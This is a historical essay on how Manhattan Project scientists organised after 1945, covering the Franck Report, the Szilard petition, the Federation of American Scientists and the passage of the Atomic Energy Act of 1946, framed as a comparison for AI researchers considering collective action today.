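# Scientists' associations and technology policy: the atomic scientists after 1945 and AI researchers today

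## Who the atomic scientists were and how they organised

The atomic scientists were scientists and engineers who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and who became politically active from 1945. Within about three months of the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, they had formed associations at the main laboratories and joined them in a national federation. They lobbied Congress to put atomic energy under the control of a civilian commission instead of the armed forces. They also campaigned for international control, under which a body above national governments would own or inspect dangerous atomic activities. Historians still disagree about how much the scientists influenced what followed. The question matters again because some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) also think their work could end in catastrophe,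 and wonder whether to organise.

A scientist-led association is a body that researchers set up and run to influence public policy. A learned society exists mainly to publish and hold meetings, and a government panel advises the officials who appointed it. The difference between an association and a panel mattered a lot in 1945, because the government already had a panel of eminent physicists and many younger scientists did not trust it to speak for them.

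### Working for the Army at one remove

The Army ran the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves, but universities and companies under contract to the Army hired most of the scientists. The University of Chicago ran the Metallurgical Laboratory (the Met Lab), the University of California ran Los Alamos in New Mexico, and the chemical company DuPont ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State. Recruits often came through academic acquaintances. Howard Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, recalls that one of his old chemistry instructors telephoned him in 1942 and offered him a place on a secret project in Chicago. In 1943 the whole group moved to Clinton Laboratories, inside an army reservation at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Army decided whom Gest could talk to, although he worked for a chemist he knew.

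The Army restricted what scientists could tell each other more tightly at some sites than at others, and this difference shaped their politics after the war. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Katherine Drueding, 2004), a history thesis that draws heavily on Alice Kimball Smith's standard account of the movement, describes strict compartments at Chicago and Oak Ridge, where scientists knew only their own part of the work. At Los Alamos, the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that all scientists with clearance be free to discuss their findings with each other. Scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge came out of the war suspicious of military management, while those from Los Alamos were readier to believe Oppenheimer when he told them that the people in charge meant well.

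The Army also restricted communication between sites. In 1945 it suddenly banned telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos, and the physicist Leo Szilard inferred from the ban that a test of the bomb was close.

But the military also connected the scientists as never before by gathering them at Oak Ridge, Chicago, Hanford and Los Alamos, as Daniel Garisto (2021) points out in *December 1945*. People who would have spent those years in dozens of separate departments shared laboratories and grievances. Some moved between sites, as Gest's group had, so they had old colleagues elsewhere to call on once the telephone lines reopened.

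A few had organised before, in the American Association of Scientific Workers, which opened its first chapter in Boston in 1938. Garisto describes it as openly political, close to a trade union, and a product of the unemployment that scientists suffered in the Depression. Oppenheimer was an early member. The association splintered after the Soviet Union signed its pact with Nazi Germany in 1939, and many physicists went into war work. It left behind some experience of political work, but the historian Jessica Wang told Peter Gwynne in an interview for *When Physics Faced the Darkest Part of Reality* that scientists in 1945 had no specific model for engaging the public.

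### The Franck Report

Unease about the bomb surfaced first in Chicago, where the Met Lab had finished most of its work before the other laboratories and people had time to think. In April 1945 James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate at the laboratory, warned in a memorandum that the secrecy rules would become intolerable if scientists had to choose between their consciences and their oath. On 2 June, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the laboratory's head, Arthur Compton, briefed his staff on the Interim Committee, which was advising Secretary of War Henry Stimson on the bomb. Franck then chaired a committee of seven on the political and social questions. Its members included Szilard, the chemist Glenn Seaborg and Eugene Rabinowitch, who later edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The committee finished its work on 11 June.

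The *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), by Franck, Hughes and colleagues, is generally called *The Franck Report*. Its summary predicts that the United States could keep the bomb to itself for a few years at most, because scientists in other countries already knew the basic facts. Without international control, the committee expected an arms race to begin as soon as the world learned that the weapon existed. The committee therefore concluded that the government should judge any use of the bomb by its effect on the chances of an international agreement. It asked for a decision based on "long-range national policy rather than military expediency" (quoted in Jane Vaynman, 2005).

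The committee thought an unannounced attack on Japan would damage the chances of international control. It suggested demonstrating the bomb on a barren island, after which the United States could offer to give up the weapon if others did the same. It added a condition that popular accounts often omit. If the prospects for control looked poor, it would be better neither to use the bomb nor to demonstrate it. The committee reasoned that the only real secret was that the bomb worked, and that without this knowledge other governments would enter the arms race later and have to guess whether a bomb was possible.

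The case for international control depended almost entirely on whether the Soviet Union would ever have accepted it, and knowledge of physics did little to answer that question. Franck's committee partly conceded this in the preamble to the Franck Report, writing that the project's scientists "do not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". The committee then discussed those problems at length, on the ground that the scientists knew of a danger that the public did not.

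Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, who made up the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee, had better access and disagreed with Franck. On 16 June the Science Panel (1945) partly supported his position by advising the government to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the work before using the weapon. But the panel could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

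### The poll and the petition

In July the Met Lab polled 150 of its scientists. *The atomic bomb* (2026) dates the survey to 12 July and traces it to a request from Groves. Fifteen per cent wanted the bomb used in whatever way was militarily most effective. Forty-six per cent chose a "military demonstration in Japan", followed by a renewed chance to surrender before full use. Twenty-six per cent preferred a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, 11 per cent wanted a public demonstration and no military use, and 2 per cent wanted to keep the weapon secret and unused.

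Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy for the project's sites, later added the first two groups and reported that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960 *U.S. News and World Report* added the second and third groups and found that 72 per cent favoured a demonstration first. Both totals include the 46 per cent in the second group, whose answer was ambiguous, so any claim that "the scientists" opposed or supported the bombing depends on how that answer is read.

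Szilard meanwhile petitioned President Harry Truman directly. In his first draft, dated 3 July, he asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in that phase of the war. It drew 59 signatures in Chicago, but he never submitted it, according to the notes to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*. He sent copies to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos with a cover letter dated 4 July, reminding colleagues that people condemned the Germans who had stayed silent about Nazi crimes. He then softened the text to win more support. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, the signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

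They reasoned that the danger of a German bomb, which had justified the work, had passed. In their view, a country that used the weapon first would set a precedent, and if rival powers later held such weapons without control, American cities would be under threat of sudden destruction. They concluded that the American lead brought an "obligation of restraint".

Szilard and 69 others at the Met Lab signed the petition to the president. At least two were soldiers in the Army's technical detachment. The usual figure of seventy signatures covers only Chicago. In the National Archives, Gest found at least 67 more on an Oak Ridge version, including his own, and 18 on a draft of 13 July. He puts the total at about 152. (Charles Ferguson, a later president of the Federation of American Scientists, writes in a *President's Message* that seventy people signed the Franck Report, apparently confusing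 it with the petition.) Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating the petition at Los Alamos.

The petition never reached Truman. Szilard's colleagues pressed him to use official channels, and he reluctantly handed the papers to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed them to Nichols, who forwarded them to Groves on 25 July. In an accompanying letter, Nichols recommended that they go on to the President "with the proper comments", because this would help keep the scientists' political activity in proper channels. Groves held them until 1 August. The Nuclear Museum attributes the delay to his fear for the project's secrecy and his long dislike of Szilard. Truman was still in Europe then, and Stimson's assistant put the papers in a secret file.

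That file includes an envelope that Szilard had sealed, with a request that only the person who opened the President's mail should open it, but someone along the way tore it open. In a May 1946 memorandum, Captain Gordon Arneson, a War Department officer, wrote that the matter had gone no further because the proper authorities had already settled the question and the scientists had had their chance to speak through the Scientific Panel.

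### From site associations to a federation

Groups formed at most of the major laboratories soon after the bombings. (Gest remembers one at Clinton Laboratories as early as 1944 or the start of 1945.) The best known were the Association of Los Alamos Scientists, its counterpart at Oak Ridge, and the Atomic Scientists of Chicago. For two months they kept quiet in public at the War Department's request. They ended their silence on 3 October over the May-Johnson bill, which many of them read as a plan for military control of their field. The Chicago group sent telegrams to Los Alamos, and the Oak Ridge group telephoned New York. By 31 October people from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists. In January 1946, as scientists from outside the project joined, it became the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

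The organisation's members were mostly young. Drueding reports that only six of the 23 delegates at the Washington office in November 1945 were thirty-five or older. Some well-known scientists helped to lead the movement, including the chemist Harold Urey and the physicist Edward Condon, but the four members of the Scientific Panel stayed out, and Lawrence discouraged others from joining. The disagreement was partly about how scientists should take part in politics. Wang describes senior scientists who thought grassroots politics unsuitable, even unprofessional, and preferred to deal directly with policymakers, to whom they had ready access.

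Membership figures vary with the source and with what is counted. *Atomic Scientists Form Federation* (1945), a press cable in the *Manawatu Times*, reported that the Federation included upwards of 90 per cent of the 1,300 scientific workers behind the bomb, presumably the Federation's own claim. The FAS's *Our History* gives nearly 2,500 members by 1948. A figure of 3,000 also circulates. It comes from Adam Briggle's encyclopedia entry, *Federation of American Scientists*, and refers to the whole loose "scientists' movement" rather than to FAS membership. On any of these figures, the movement included most of the bomb's makers and a small minority of American scientists.

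People belonged to local associations, which together made up the national FAS. The entry *Federation of American Scientists* (2016) in SNAC, an online catalogue of archives, lists seven associations at the formal start in 1946. Not all were at bomb laboratories. The University of Chicago Library holds the records of a Washington Association of Scientists, which formed in January 1946. Briggle counts about thirty chapters in the 1950s, mostly working independently, and two by 1970.

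In the Federation's February *Newsletter* (1948), the executive secretary reported that the Washington office had two staff, one of whom was secretary, bookkeeper and keeper of the files. In a typical month, collecting information took 80 hours, dealing with the press 40, letters 30, and memoranda and newsletters another 30. Speeches and conferences took ten hours, as did problems of secrecy and clearance. Seeking contributions was listed under "miscellaneous". The executive secretary thought the Federation would soon have to choose between staying independent on its own resources and becoming an educational body that could take outside money and work on a larger scale.

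In 1969 the Federation of American Scientists had an annual budget of about $7,000 and a staff made up mostly of volunteers. Jeremy Stone became president in 1970 and was the only employee for five years. He rebuilt the membership, and the organisation eventually grew into something like a think tank. In 2004 it had a budget of $3 million, of which members' dues supplied $125,000.

Several bodies with similar names did different jobs. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists was a handful of eminent people who raised money for the movement. *Between Pacifism and Nuclear Energy (1930-1955)* (2007) dates it to August 1946. Albert Einstein chaired it, and Urey, Szilard, Hans Bethe and Linus Pauling were members. It had no rank and file, so it could sign an appeal but could not send large numbers of constituents to lobby senators. In *Old Anti-nuclear Movie from FAS*, the FAS recalls setting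 up a National Committee on Atomic Information to brief the press and produce material for public education.

The Atomic Scientists of Chicago began publishing a magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in December 1945, according to SNAC's entry on the group's records. In 1950 it printed *The Facts About the Hydrogen Bomb*, a broadcast by Bethe, Brown and colleagues. By then a separate foundation held the magazine's copyright, and each issue carried a notice that the opinions in it were not the official views of any organisation. Physicists founded Britain's Atomic Scientists' Association, a national body independent of the FAS, in 1946.

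### "No secret, no defense, world control"

The "no secret" in the movement's slogan meant that other countries did not need to discover any hidden principle to build a bomb. The Federation's spokesmen told congressmen in November 1945 that every nation already knew the fundamental science. Some opponents took the slogan as a proposal to give secrets away, which may be part of why Garisto calls it ambiguous. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, which fit both the slogan and the Franck committee's forecast of a few years.

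The claim that there was "no defense" against atomic bombs rested on how few bombers had to get through. An air force that shot down nine bombers in ten would have won a great victory over ordinary bombing, but if the bombers carried atomic bombs, the tenth would still destroy a city.

The scientists reasoned that only an agreement on "world control" could make anyone safe, because secrecy could not keep the weapon from rivals and no defence could stop it. A reader could accept both premises and still prefer deterrence, which means holding enough bombs to make any attack suicidal. That is roughly what the great powers did, and Inkstick's essay on the Manhattan Project scientists and world government presents international control as the radical alternative. The premises were technical, but choosing between control and deterrence takes a judgement about governments, on which the scientists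 had no special authority. Compton had something like this in mind when he urged activists to make clear that they spoke as citizens on political matters. Most of them did not accept this distinction. They thought that having made the bomb gave them a duty to say what should be done with it.

### How such groups act, and how to judge them

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who object to what their organisation is doing can leave it ("exit") or try to change it from within ("voice"). A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could credibly leave, but an organisation that critics can easily leave may lose the people most likely to complain. Leaving for other reasons is not a protest, as when Gest returned to graduate study because the war had ended.

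The Franck Report and the petition were a weak form of voice. Both objected in private, through the employer's own channels, without threatening a stoppage. After August 1945 the atomic scientists could also address people outside the project, and the methods they used are still in use. They lobbied senators on particular bills. They educated the public through lectures, films and the *Bulletin*. Some gave expert advice. In November 1945 movement scientists began technical studies of whether inspectors could detect weapons production, and in January a War Department committee that included several of them took over the studies. The remaining method is to refuse the work, alone or together.

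It is easy to credit any of these methods with whatever happened next, so it helps to ask the same three questions of every campaign:

- Did the outcome match the demand?
- Would it have happened anyway?
- Did it last?

The Szilard petition shows why it is not enough to ask whether the outcome matched the demand. Its main condition was that the United States not use the bomb unless surrender terms had been published "in detail" and Japan had refused them. The United States, Britain and China published terms in the Potsdam Declaration on 26 July 1945, Japan's government did not accept them, and the bombs fell on 6 and 9 August. This arguably met the condition, but the signers could have fairly replied that the terms were not detailed enough, since they left out the future of the emperor, which mattered greatly in Tokyo. Their other request, that Truman weigh their arguments before deciding,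 plainly failed.

Any match between the petition and the Declaration would have come about without the petition, because the Allies published the Declaration six days before the petition arrived at Stimson's office. Truman had never seen the petition. Even if he had, its seventy signatures from Chicago would probably not have changed his mind, though nobody can be sure. The best evidence is the case of Ralph Bard, Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, who dissented from the committee's advice to use the bomb without warning. According to Smith, whom Gest quotes, Bard met Truman in person and argued that the naval blockade had made an invasion unnecessary. Truman assured him that he had given the matter careful attention, and nothing changed. Truman also later told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough.

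The petition produced no policy. Szilard said in 1960 that he had not expected it to alter events and had wanted the scientists to go on record. When he tried to publish the text after Hiroshima, Groves had it classified as secret. An officer told Szilard that readers might otherwise conclude there had been dissension in the project. The text was not published until 1958.

Of the eleven members of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago whom SNAC names, four had signed the July petition: Szilard, John Simpson, Kenneth Cole and Robert Mulliken. They might well have organised in the autumn without the petition, but by then they had learned what happened to a protest that went through Groves's office.

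## The view that organised scientists changed the law

On 3 October 1945 Truman asked Congress for a law on atomic energy, and two members introduced a bill that the War Department had already written. Most of the organised atomic scientists hated the bill. Ten months later Truman signed a different law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which moved the American atomic programme from the Army to a civilian commission. The scientists had campaigned for something close to this, so they appear to have changed the law.

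Several writers conclude that organised scientists changed the law, or come close to saying so. Alice Kimball Smith's *A Peril and a Hope* (1965) is the fullest account of the campaign and is sympathetic to it. Donald Strickland, in *Scientists in Politics* (1968), called the campaign "the first large confrontation of scientists and politicians in American history". Garisto quotes that line and credits the physicists with shaping the next half-century of science in government. The Federation of American Scientists claims that it was "instrumental" in passing the Act and that the Act kept the nuclear arsenal under civilian control.

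The record supports this view fairly well for the autumn of 1945, when the War Department's bill died, but less well for the spring of 1946, when Congress rewrote the bill the scientists preferred.

### The War Department's bill

Officials had been working on the law for more than a year. In July 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of the government's wartime research, helped write a proposal for permanent legislation. In the summer of 1945 two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, turned it into a bill for the Interim Committee. They modelled it on the structure of the Manhattan Project and wanted experts to run atomic energy with little political interference. Their draft provided for nine commissioners, four of them military. Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced a revised version as the May-Johnson bill.

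Under the bill, the commissioners would work part-time while a full-time administrator and a deputy handled daily operations. Serving officers could hold either post. The administrator also had to keep the deputy fully informed, which readers at the Met Lab took as a sign that the War Department intended to appoint an Army officer with a Navy officer under him. Drueding thinks they read too much into the wording, since the bill neither required officers nor barred them. But the commission would have been very powerful whoever ran it. It would have taken custody of ores, plants, patents and technical information, and had authority over research involving fission or transmutation (the change of one element into another) on any scale, which, read literally, included small experiments in university laboratories.

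The penalties alarmed people too. Someone who broke the security rules could go to prison for ten years, and someone who passed on information intending to endanger the United States could go for thirty. The commission would write the rules itself. (Accounts disagree about the fine for the lesser offence. Garisto gives $10,000, while Drueding and Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill* give $100,000.)

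According to Drueding, the scientists worried even more about what the bill left out. It made no allowance for a future international agreement and barely touched on peaceful uses. Howard Curtis, a physicist at Oak Ridge, said that a scientist abroad would conclude that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way". The State Department had objected to the draft in August because it was still trying to work out an international agreement.

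### The October campaign

The scientists saw the bill late. Szilard brought copies to the Met Lab around 9 October, and the Atomic Scientists of Chicago met that evening to discuss it. On 9 October May's House Military Affairs Committee heard Secretary of War Robert Patterson, Groves, Bush and Conant, and then closed its hearings. Szilard, Condon and Urey called the single day of testimony a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion", according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

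The bill also split the four physicists on the Scientific Panel, who had asked their younger colleagues to trust them. On 11 October Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram for public release, but Compton did not. The three argued that the country needed some law quickly so that work could go on, and that well-informed people had thought this bill through. Herbert Anderson, a Los Alamos physicist visiting Chicago, wrote home that his confidence in all four was shaken. He guessed that they "were duped" and had never seen the text.

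Anderson may have been right. There was a rumour that Groves had only described the bill to the panel orally and had not mentioned that it could allow military control. Drueding found nothing to confirm the rumour, but Oppenheimer's testimony the following week is consistent with it. He told a congressional committee that he did not know much about the bill, and that "you could do almost anything under that bill". He hoped a wise commission would use that freedom well, and he continued to support the bill.

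Scientists at Los Alamos found it hard to oppose Oppenheimer, who kept telephoning and sending telegrams to calm them. William Higinbotham, who chaired their association, wrote to Chicago on 16 October that they were discussing the bill intensely but had not reached agreement. Even so, by the end of the month all four main Manhattan Project sites had agreed to send people to Washington, who would meet senators three times a week.

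An advance party had been working from the Wardman Park Hotel in Washington since 15 October. May gave way to the protests and held a second day of hearings on 18 October. Szilard and Anderson testified that the bill would keep young scientists out of the field. Szilard also handed in a petition from the Chicago and Oak Ridge associations. Probably their best argument was that the commission's security rules could hide its decisions from people who might criticise them, so it would in practice answer to nobody. Compton criticised the security provisions as well, although he had complained to his brother earlier that month that some "scientific boys" had helped "muddy the waters" by insisting on airing their views to congressmen.

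The scientists lobbied through visits, letters, telegrams, telephone calls and newspaper articles, and taught a good deal of elementary physics. They also needed legal advice on what the bill's clauses would allow, and Edward Levi, a law professor at the University of Chicago who later became US attorney general, served as the Federation's counsel on the legislation.

The scientists could explain the bomb, but they were too few to threaten a senator's re-election. Their allies, which had members all over the country, included the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau, the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions. Supporters also formed an Emergency Conference for the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy.

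Not every scientist agreed with the campaign. Fifty scientists in San Diego wrote to their congressmen on 5 November to oppose the bill, but two hundred people from the California Institute of Technology and other institutions around Los Angeles, including Oppenheimer, signed an open letter supporting it. They described themselves as "private citizens".

Time's *The Guilty Men* reported that scientists' protests had flooded May's committee and that the committee had begun overhauling the bill. The magazine added that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown, though nobody seems to have done it. In the week of 22 October the committee narrowed the commission's powers and softened the security provisions, but the changes did not satisfy the bill's opponents. The Truman administration started backing away from the bill early in November, and Truman withdrew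 his support before the end of the month. By December so many senators opposed the bill that the Senate did not take it up.

### Who wrote the McMahon bill

The scientists had found an ally in Brien McMahon, a first-term Democratic senator from Connecticut. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks McMahon saw a chance to make his name by taking up atomic energy (*Liminal 1946*, 2013). McMahon persuaded the Senate to set up a Special Committee on Atomic Energy and became its chairman. Hearings opened on 27 November, with scientists as the main witnesses and Condon as the committee's adviser. The movement called its lessons "physics for senators". On 20 December McMahon introduced his own bill.

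Accounts differ about who drafted the McMahon bill. The Y-12 National Security Complex, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge, credits McMahon in its history, while the National WWII Museum credits his committee. Others name the Senate Military Affairs Committee, which is hard to believe because Johnson, a senior member of that committee, had his name on the rival bill. Drueding attributes the draft to a young assistant to the special committee's counsel and sees the Chicago scientists' influence clearly in the text.

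Drueding's version is the most specific, and it fits what is known of the committee's staff. James Newman was the committee's counsel, and the lawyer Byron Miller worked under him. The scientists' associations probably did not write the bill, but the people who did had listened to them closely. The bill addressed all of the associations' main objections to May-Johnson, and Wellerstein remarks that it looked like something the scientists would have written.

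Miller also published a long article on the Act, *A Law Is Passed* (Miller, 1948). He appears to be the unnamed legal scholar whom the National WWII Museum quotes as calling the scientists "a major political factor in the formulation of atomic energy legislation". If so, that judgement comes from someone who saw the lobbying at first hand and had been on the scientists' side.

Much of the early historical writing has a similar problem. Smith had lived at Los Alamos during the war, and Drueding objects that she is uncritical of everyone involved. The official history, Hewlett and Anderson's *The New World* (1962), drew on classified files, but according to Hewlett, Atomic Energy Commission officials could have the text changed.

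### From the hearings to the votes

The McMahon bill met little resistance in its first few weeks. When hearings began in January, the Secretary of the Navy, James Forrestal, complained that it gave the armed services no formal link to the new commission. Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill* lists Groves's reasons for opposing the bill. He thought its security provisions were weak and the military's role was too small. He wanted commissioners to serve part-time because he expected more eminent people to accept such posts, and he did not want civilians to hold the finished weapons. Speaking for the scientists, the biochemist Harrison Davies told the committee that more than 1,500 Manhattan Project scientists and engineers supported the bill.

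Truman then firmly backed McMahon. In his *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control* (1946), dated 1 February, he asked for a commission "composed exclusively of civilians" who worked full-time for the government. He also wanted government ownership of all fissionable material and a guarantee that controls on information would not stifle research. Even Patterson testified for civilian control on 14 February, though without much enthusiasm.

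Two days later the press reported that Canada had arrested 22 people on suspicion of spying for the Soviet Union. The defector Igor Gouzenko had exposed the ring. According to Wellerstein, Groves leaked the story. Groves was not very worried about the ring, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he thought important, but the news was useful against people who wanted less secrecy. He also said publicly that "loose talk among irresponsible scientists" and the Senate hearings had given away more about the bomb in four weeks than had leaked in the whole war.

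Almost overnight, Congress was receiving very few letters in favour of the bill. McMahon called Groves and J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), to a closed session, where Groves revealed that the British physicist Alan Nunn May had passed information on the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents. After that, conservative members of the committee could demand changes.

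On 12 March Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan proposed a military liaison board. The commission would have to consult it on anything the board itself considered relevant to "the common defense and security", and the board would have "full opportunity to acquaint itself with all matters before the Commission". The scientists thought this would let officers supervise everything. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, went to Washington on 19 March to see what he could do about it. He met General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, who favoured limits on the military's power over atomic energy.

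With Eisenhower's support, Hogness and Vandenberg reworded the amendment. The board would now deal only with military applications, and the commission would keep it "fully informed" instead of opening all its business to the board. The committee adopted the new text on 2 April, with McMahon abstaining. Some of the scientists' groups thought Hogness could have got more if he had asked.

The committee also rewrote the section on secrecy in April. The Federation's leaders decided to set aside their objections and get the bill passed as fast as they could. After a long delay, the Senate took two hours to pass the bill by voice vote on 1 June.

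The House was more hostile. Its Military Affairs Committee met in closed session and added two military members to the commission. Representative J. Parnell Thomas tried to stall the bill by pointing to an investigation of alleged subversives at Oak Ridge. The scientists repeatedly appealed for telegrams in favour of the Senate version. On 20 July the House passed the bill by 265 votes to 79, with 71 amendments. A conference committee then removed most of the substantive ones, including the two military commissioners. Both houses accepted the result on 26 July.

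### The three texts compared

The first two columns below mostly follow Drueding's account. The last follows the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* as the U.S. Congress passed it.

| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill as introduced, December 1945 | Act as signed, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Nine part-time members, with a full-time administrator and deputy | Five full-time members | Five full-time members |
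| Serving officers | Could be administrator or deputy | No exemption allowing them to serve | One post, the director of military application, plus a Military Liaison Committee |
| Information | Commission sets its own secrecy rules | Commission controls release but must also spread information | Restricted Data stays secret until the Commission releases it |
| Heaviest penalty | Thirty years in prison | No more than under the Espionage Act | Death, if a jury recommends it |
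| International agreements | No provision | Override the law | Override the law |

The scientists clearly won on the form of the commission. Its five members would work full-time and could hold no other job, so a strong administrator could not easily bypass them in running the programme. Serving military officers could not be commissioners because an older statute barred them from civil office, and in the Act Congress exempted only the director of military application.

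The scientists lost less over the Military Liaison Committee than they had feared in March. The committee could make written recommendations and complain to the Secretaries of War and the Navy. If either agreed, he could take the matter to the President, who would decide. The military therefore had a right to be informed and to appeal, but no veto. It did keep one advantage from Vandenberg's first draft, which was that the committee itself decided which matters related to military applications.

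The scientists lost another point in the House. One change they considered crippling was a clause letting the President authorise others to make or acquire atomic weapons. Section 6 of the Act contains much the same clause. The President may order the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, or may let the forces make their own.

### Restricted Data

The scientists' biggest defeat was over section 10. In the McMahon bill, its title was "Dissemination of Information". By the end of April it was "Control of Information", and the section contained a new legal category, Restricted Data. This covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, except data that the Commission decided it could publish safely.

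Information ordinarily becomes an official secret when an official classifies it, but under the Act atomic energy information is secret from the start, and the Commission can only release it. On a literal reading, a physicist with no clearance or government contract who worked out a bomb design at home would hold Restricted Data as soon as the design existed. Quist notes in *Security Classification of Information* that the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor are the only American statutes to have set up a programme for restricting the spread of information.

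In Wellerstein's account, nobody set out to create this. Restricted Data was the last of several awkward attempts to let the Commission enforce secrecy without making anything inherently secret. The drafters did not consider private discovery, because the government was about to own nearly the whole field. Wellerstein calls the reasoning "monstrously bad" and the result probably unconstitutional. He also thinks the provision was much worse than the May-Johnson bill, under which the commission would have classified documents much as the Army and Navy did.

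The comparison is closer on penalties. The Act allows up to ten years in prison for disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe it will harm the United States or help a foreign nation, and up to twenty for doing so with that intent. Death or life imprisonment requires an intent to injure the United States and a jury's recommendation. No prosecution can begin without the attorney general's express direction. May-Johnson's ten-year penalty applied to any breach of the security rules, so the Act was arguably safer for a careless physicist, though not for a spy. But the Act requires the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people before they get access to Restricted Data, with a temporary exception for those the Manhattan Project had already cleared.

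Some of the bill's original openness survived. Section 10 still directs the Commission to encourage the free exchange of ideas necessary for scientific progress, and section 3 forbids it to put its own gag clauses into research contracts. Wellerstein describes half the law as free and open and the other half as very restrictive. McMahon defended the contradiction by saying that the Commission would have to find a sensible policy between the two extremes.

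Section 10 also cut off America's allies, which the scientists are unlikely to have wanted. It banned exchanges of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective safeguards existed. Britain and Canada had contributed people and knowledge to the Manhattan Project on the understanding that sharing would continue after the war. The Senate had never seen the agreement, and McMahon told Winston Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if the Senate had seen it. The British government built its own bomb, partly in response.

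The scientists fought hard against May-Johnson's secrecy rules but did little to oppose Restricted Data. Wellerstein argues that this was because the movement had lost momentum by April, and its members just wanted a law that did not put the military in charge. They may also have had little choice. In October they could hope to defeat a bill and get a better one, but by April, after the spy case, defeating the McMahon bill would probably have led to a worse one.

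### Would May-Johnson have failed anyway?

Vandenberg had used a parliamentary manoeuvre to hold up the May-Johnson bill in the Senate, but his motive seems to have been different from the scientists'. He wanted a joint committee of both houses to handle atomic energy, which gave him a reason to stop the bill whether or not any physicist called on him. He was hardly alarmed by the Army's influence, since five months later he proposed giving the military a formal role. His hold still gave the scientists time. Without it, the bill might have gone a long way before they had settled in Washington.

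The White House may also have had its own reasons. Royall and Marbury had planned for commissioners with indefinite terms whom the President could not easily remove, which any President would probably dislike. But the texts don't fully support this explanation. By October, according to Drueding, the President could remove May-Johnson's leading officials at any time in the "national interest". The Act that Truman signed is stricter, since it allows the President to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Limits on his power may have irritated Truman in 1945, but he was evidently willing to accept them.

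The better evidence about Truman is the advice he received. In an analysis for Truman, John Snyder, who directed the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, objected that May-Johnson did too little for research on peaceful uses and argued that a good bill should rest on scientific expertise. This was close to the scientists' own case. In his February letter Truman wrote that he had studied the subject further with the help of "additional technical information and expressions of public opinion developed at the hearings". Scientists had given most of the testimony at those hearings. The letter is weak evidence, because Truman was bound to be polite about a friendly committee chairman's hearings, but it suggests that the scientists influenced him and that the cause was not purely an internal quarrel.

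An older American distrust of standing armies also helped the scientists. Although the armed forces had enormous prestige after winning the war, Truman could present a civilian commission as an established principle that had been in the statutes since 1870. The scientists had to persuade Congress only that the May-Johnson bill broke this principle. That was harder than it sounds, because the bill also provided for a commission that civilians could run. The choice was about who would hold day-to-day power and whether officers could be among them, though McMahon presented it as one between military and civilian control, and most people have described it that way since.

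Power Magazine, a trade journal for the electricity industry, offers another explanation for the scientists' influence: the country could not do without them, because only they knew how to make the bombs. This probably made senators more attentive, and Oppenheimer did argue that physicists needed a law before they could get back to work. But no association threatened to strike over the bill. The scientists who opposed it seem to have relied on argument, publicity and allies, and their scarcity helped mainly by making people curious to hear them.

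If the scientists had not lobbied, Congress would probably have passed an amended version of the May-Johnson bill. The Senate would still have argued over committees, and some members would have objected to generals running a civilian agency. But probably no other group would have written to Congress in such numbers or forced May to reopen his hearings, and McMahon would have had no ready-made list of objections on which to base a bill. The scientists deserve much of the credit for the full-time commission and the exclusion of officers.

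The scientists' success also had a drawback that admiring accounts tend to leave out. By stopping the May-Johnson bill, they pushed the final debate into 1946, and the spy case broke while the new bill was still in committee. If Congress had passed an amended May-Johnson bill in November 1945, atomic information might have come under ordinary military classification. Congress could still have toughened that law after the arrests, and perhaps it would have, but it would have been amending a working system and might never have invented Restricted Data.

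### How long the settlement lasted

The Atomic Energy Commission took over the atomic programme from the Army at midnight on 1 January 1947. It lasted until 1974, when the government divided its work between new regulatory and research bodies, according to EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established*. Civilian control has lasted as an institution, and no later government has handed the programme back to the Army.

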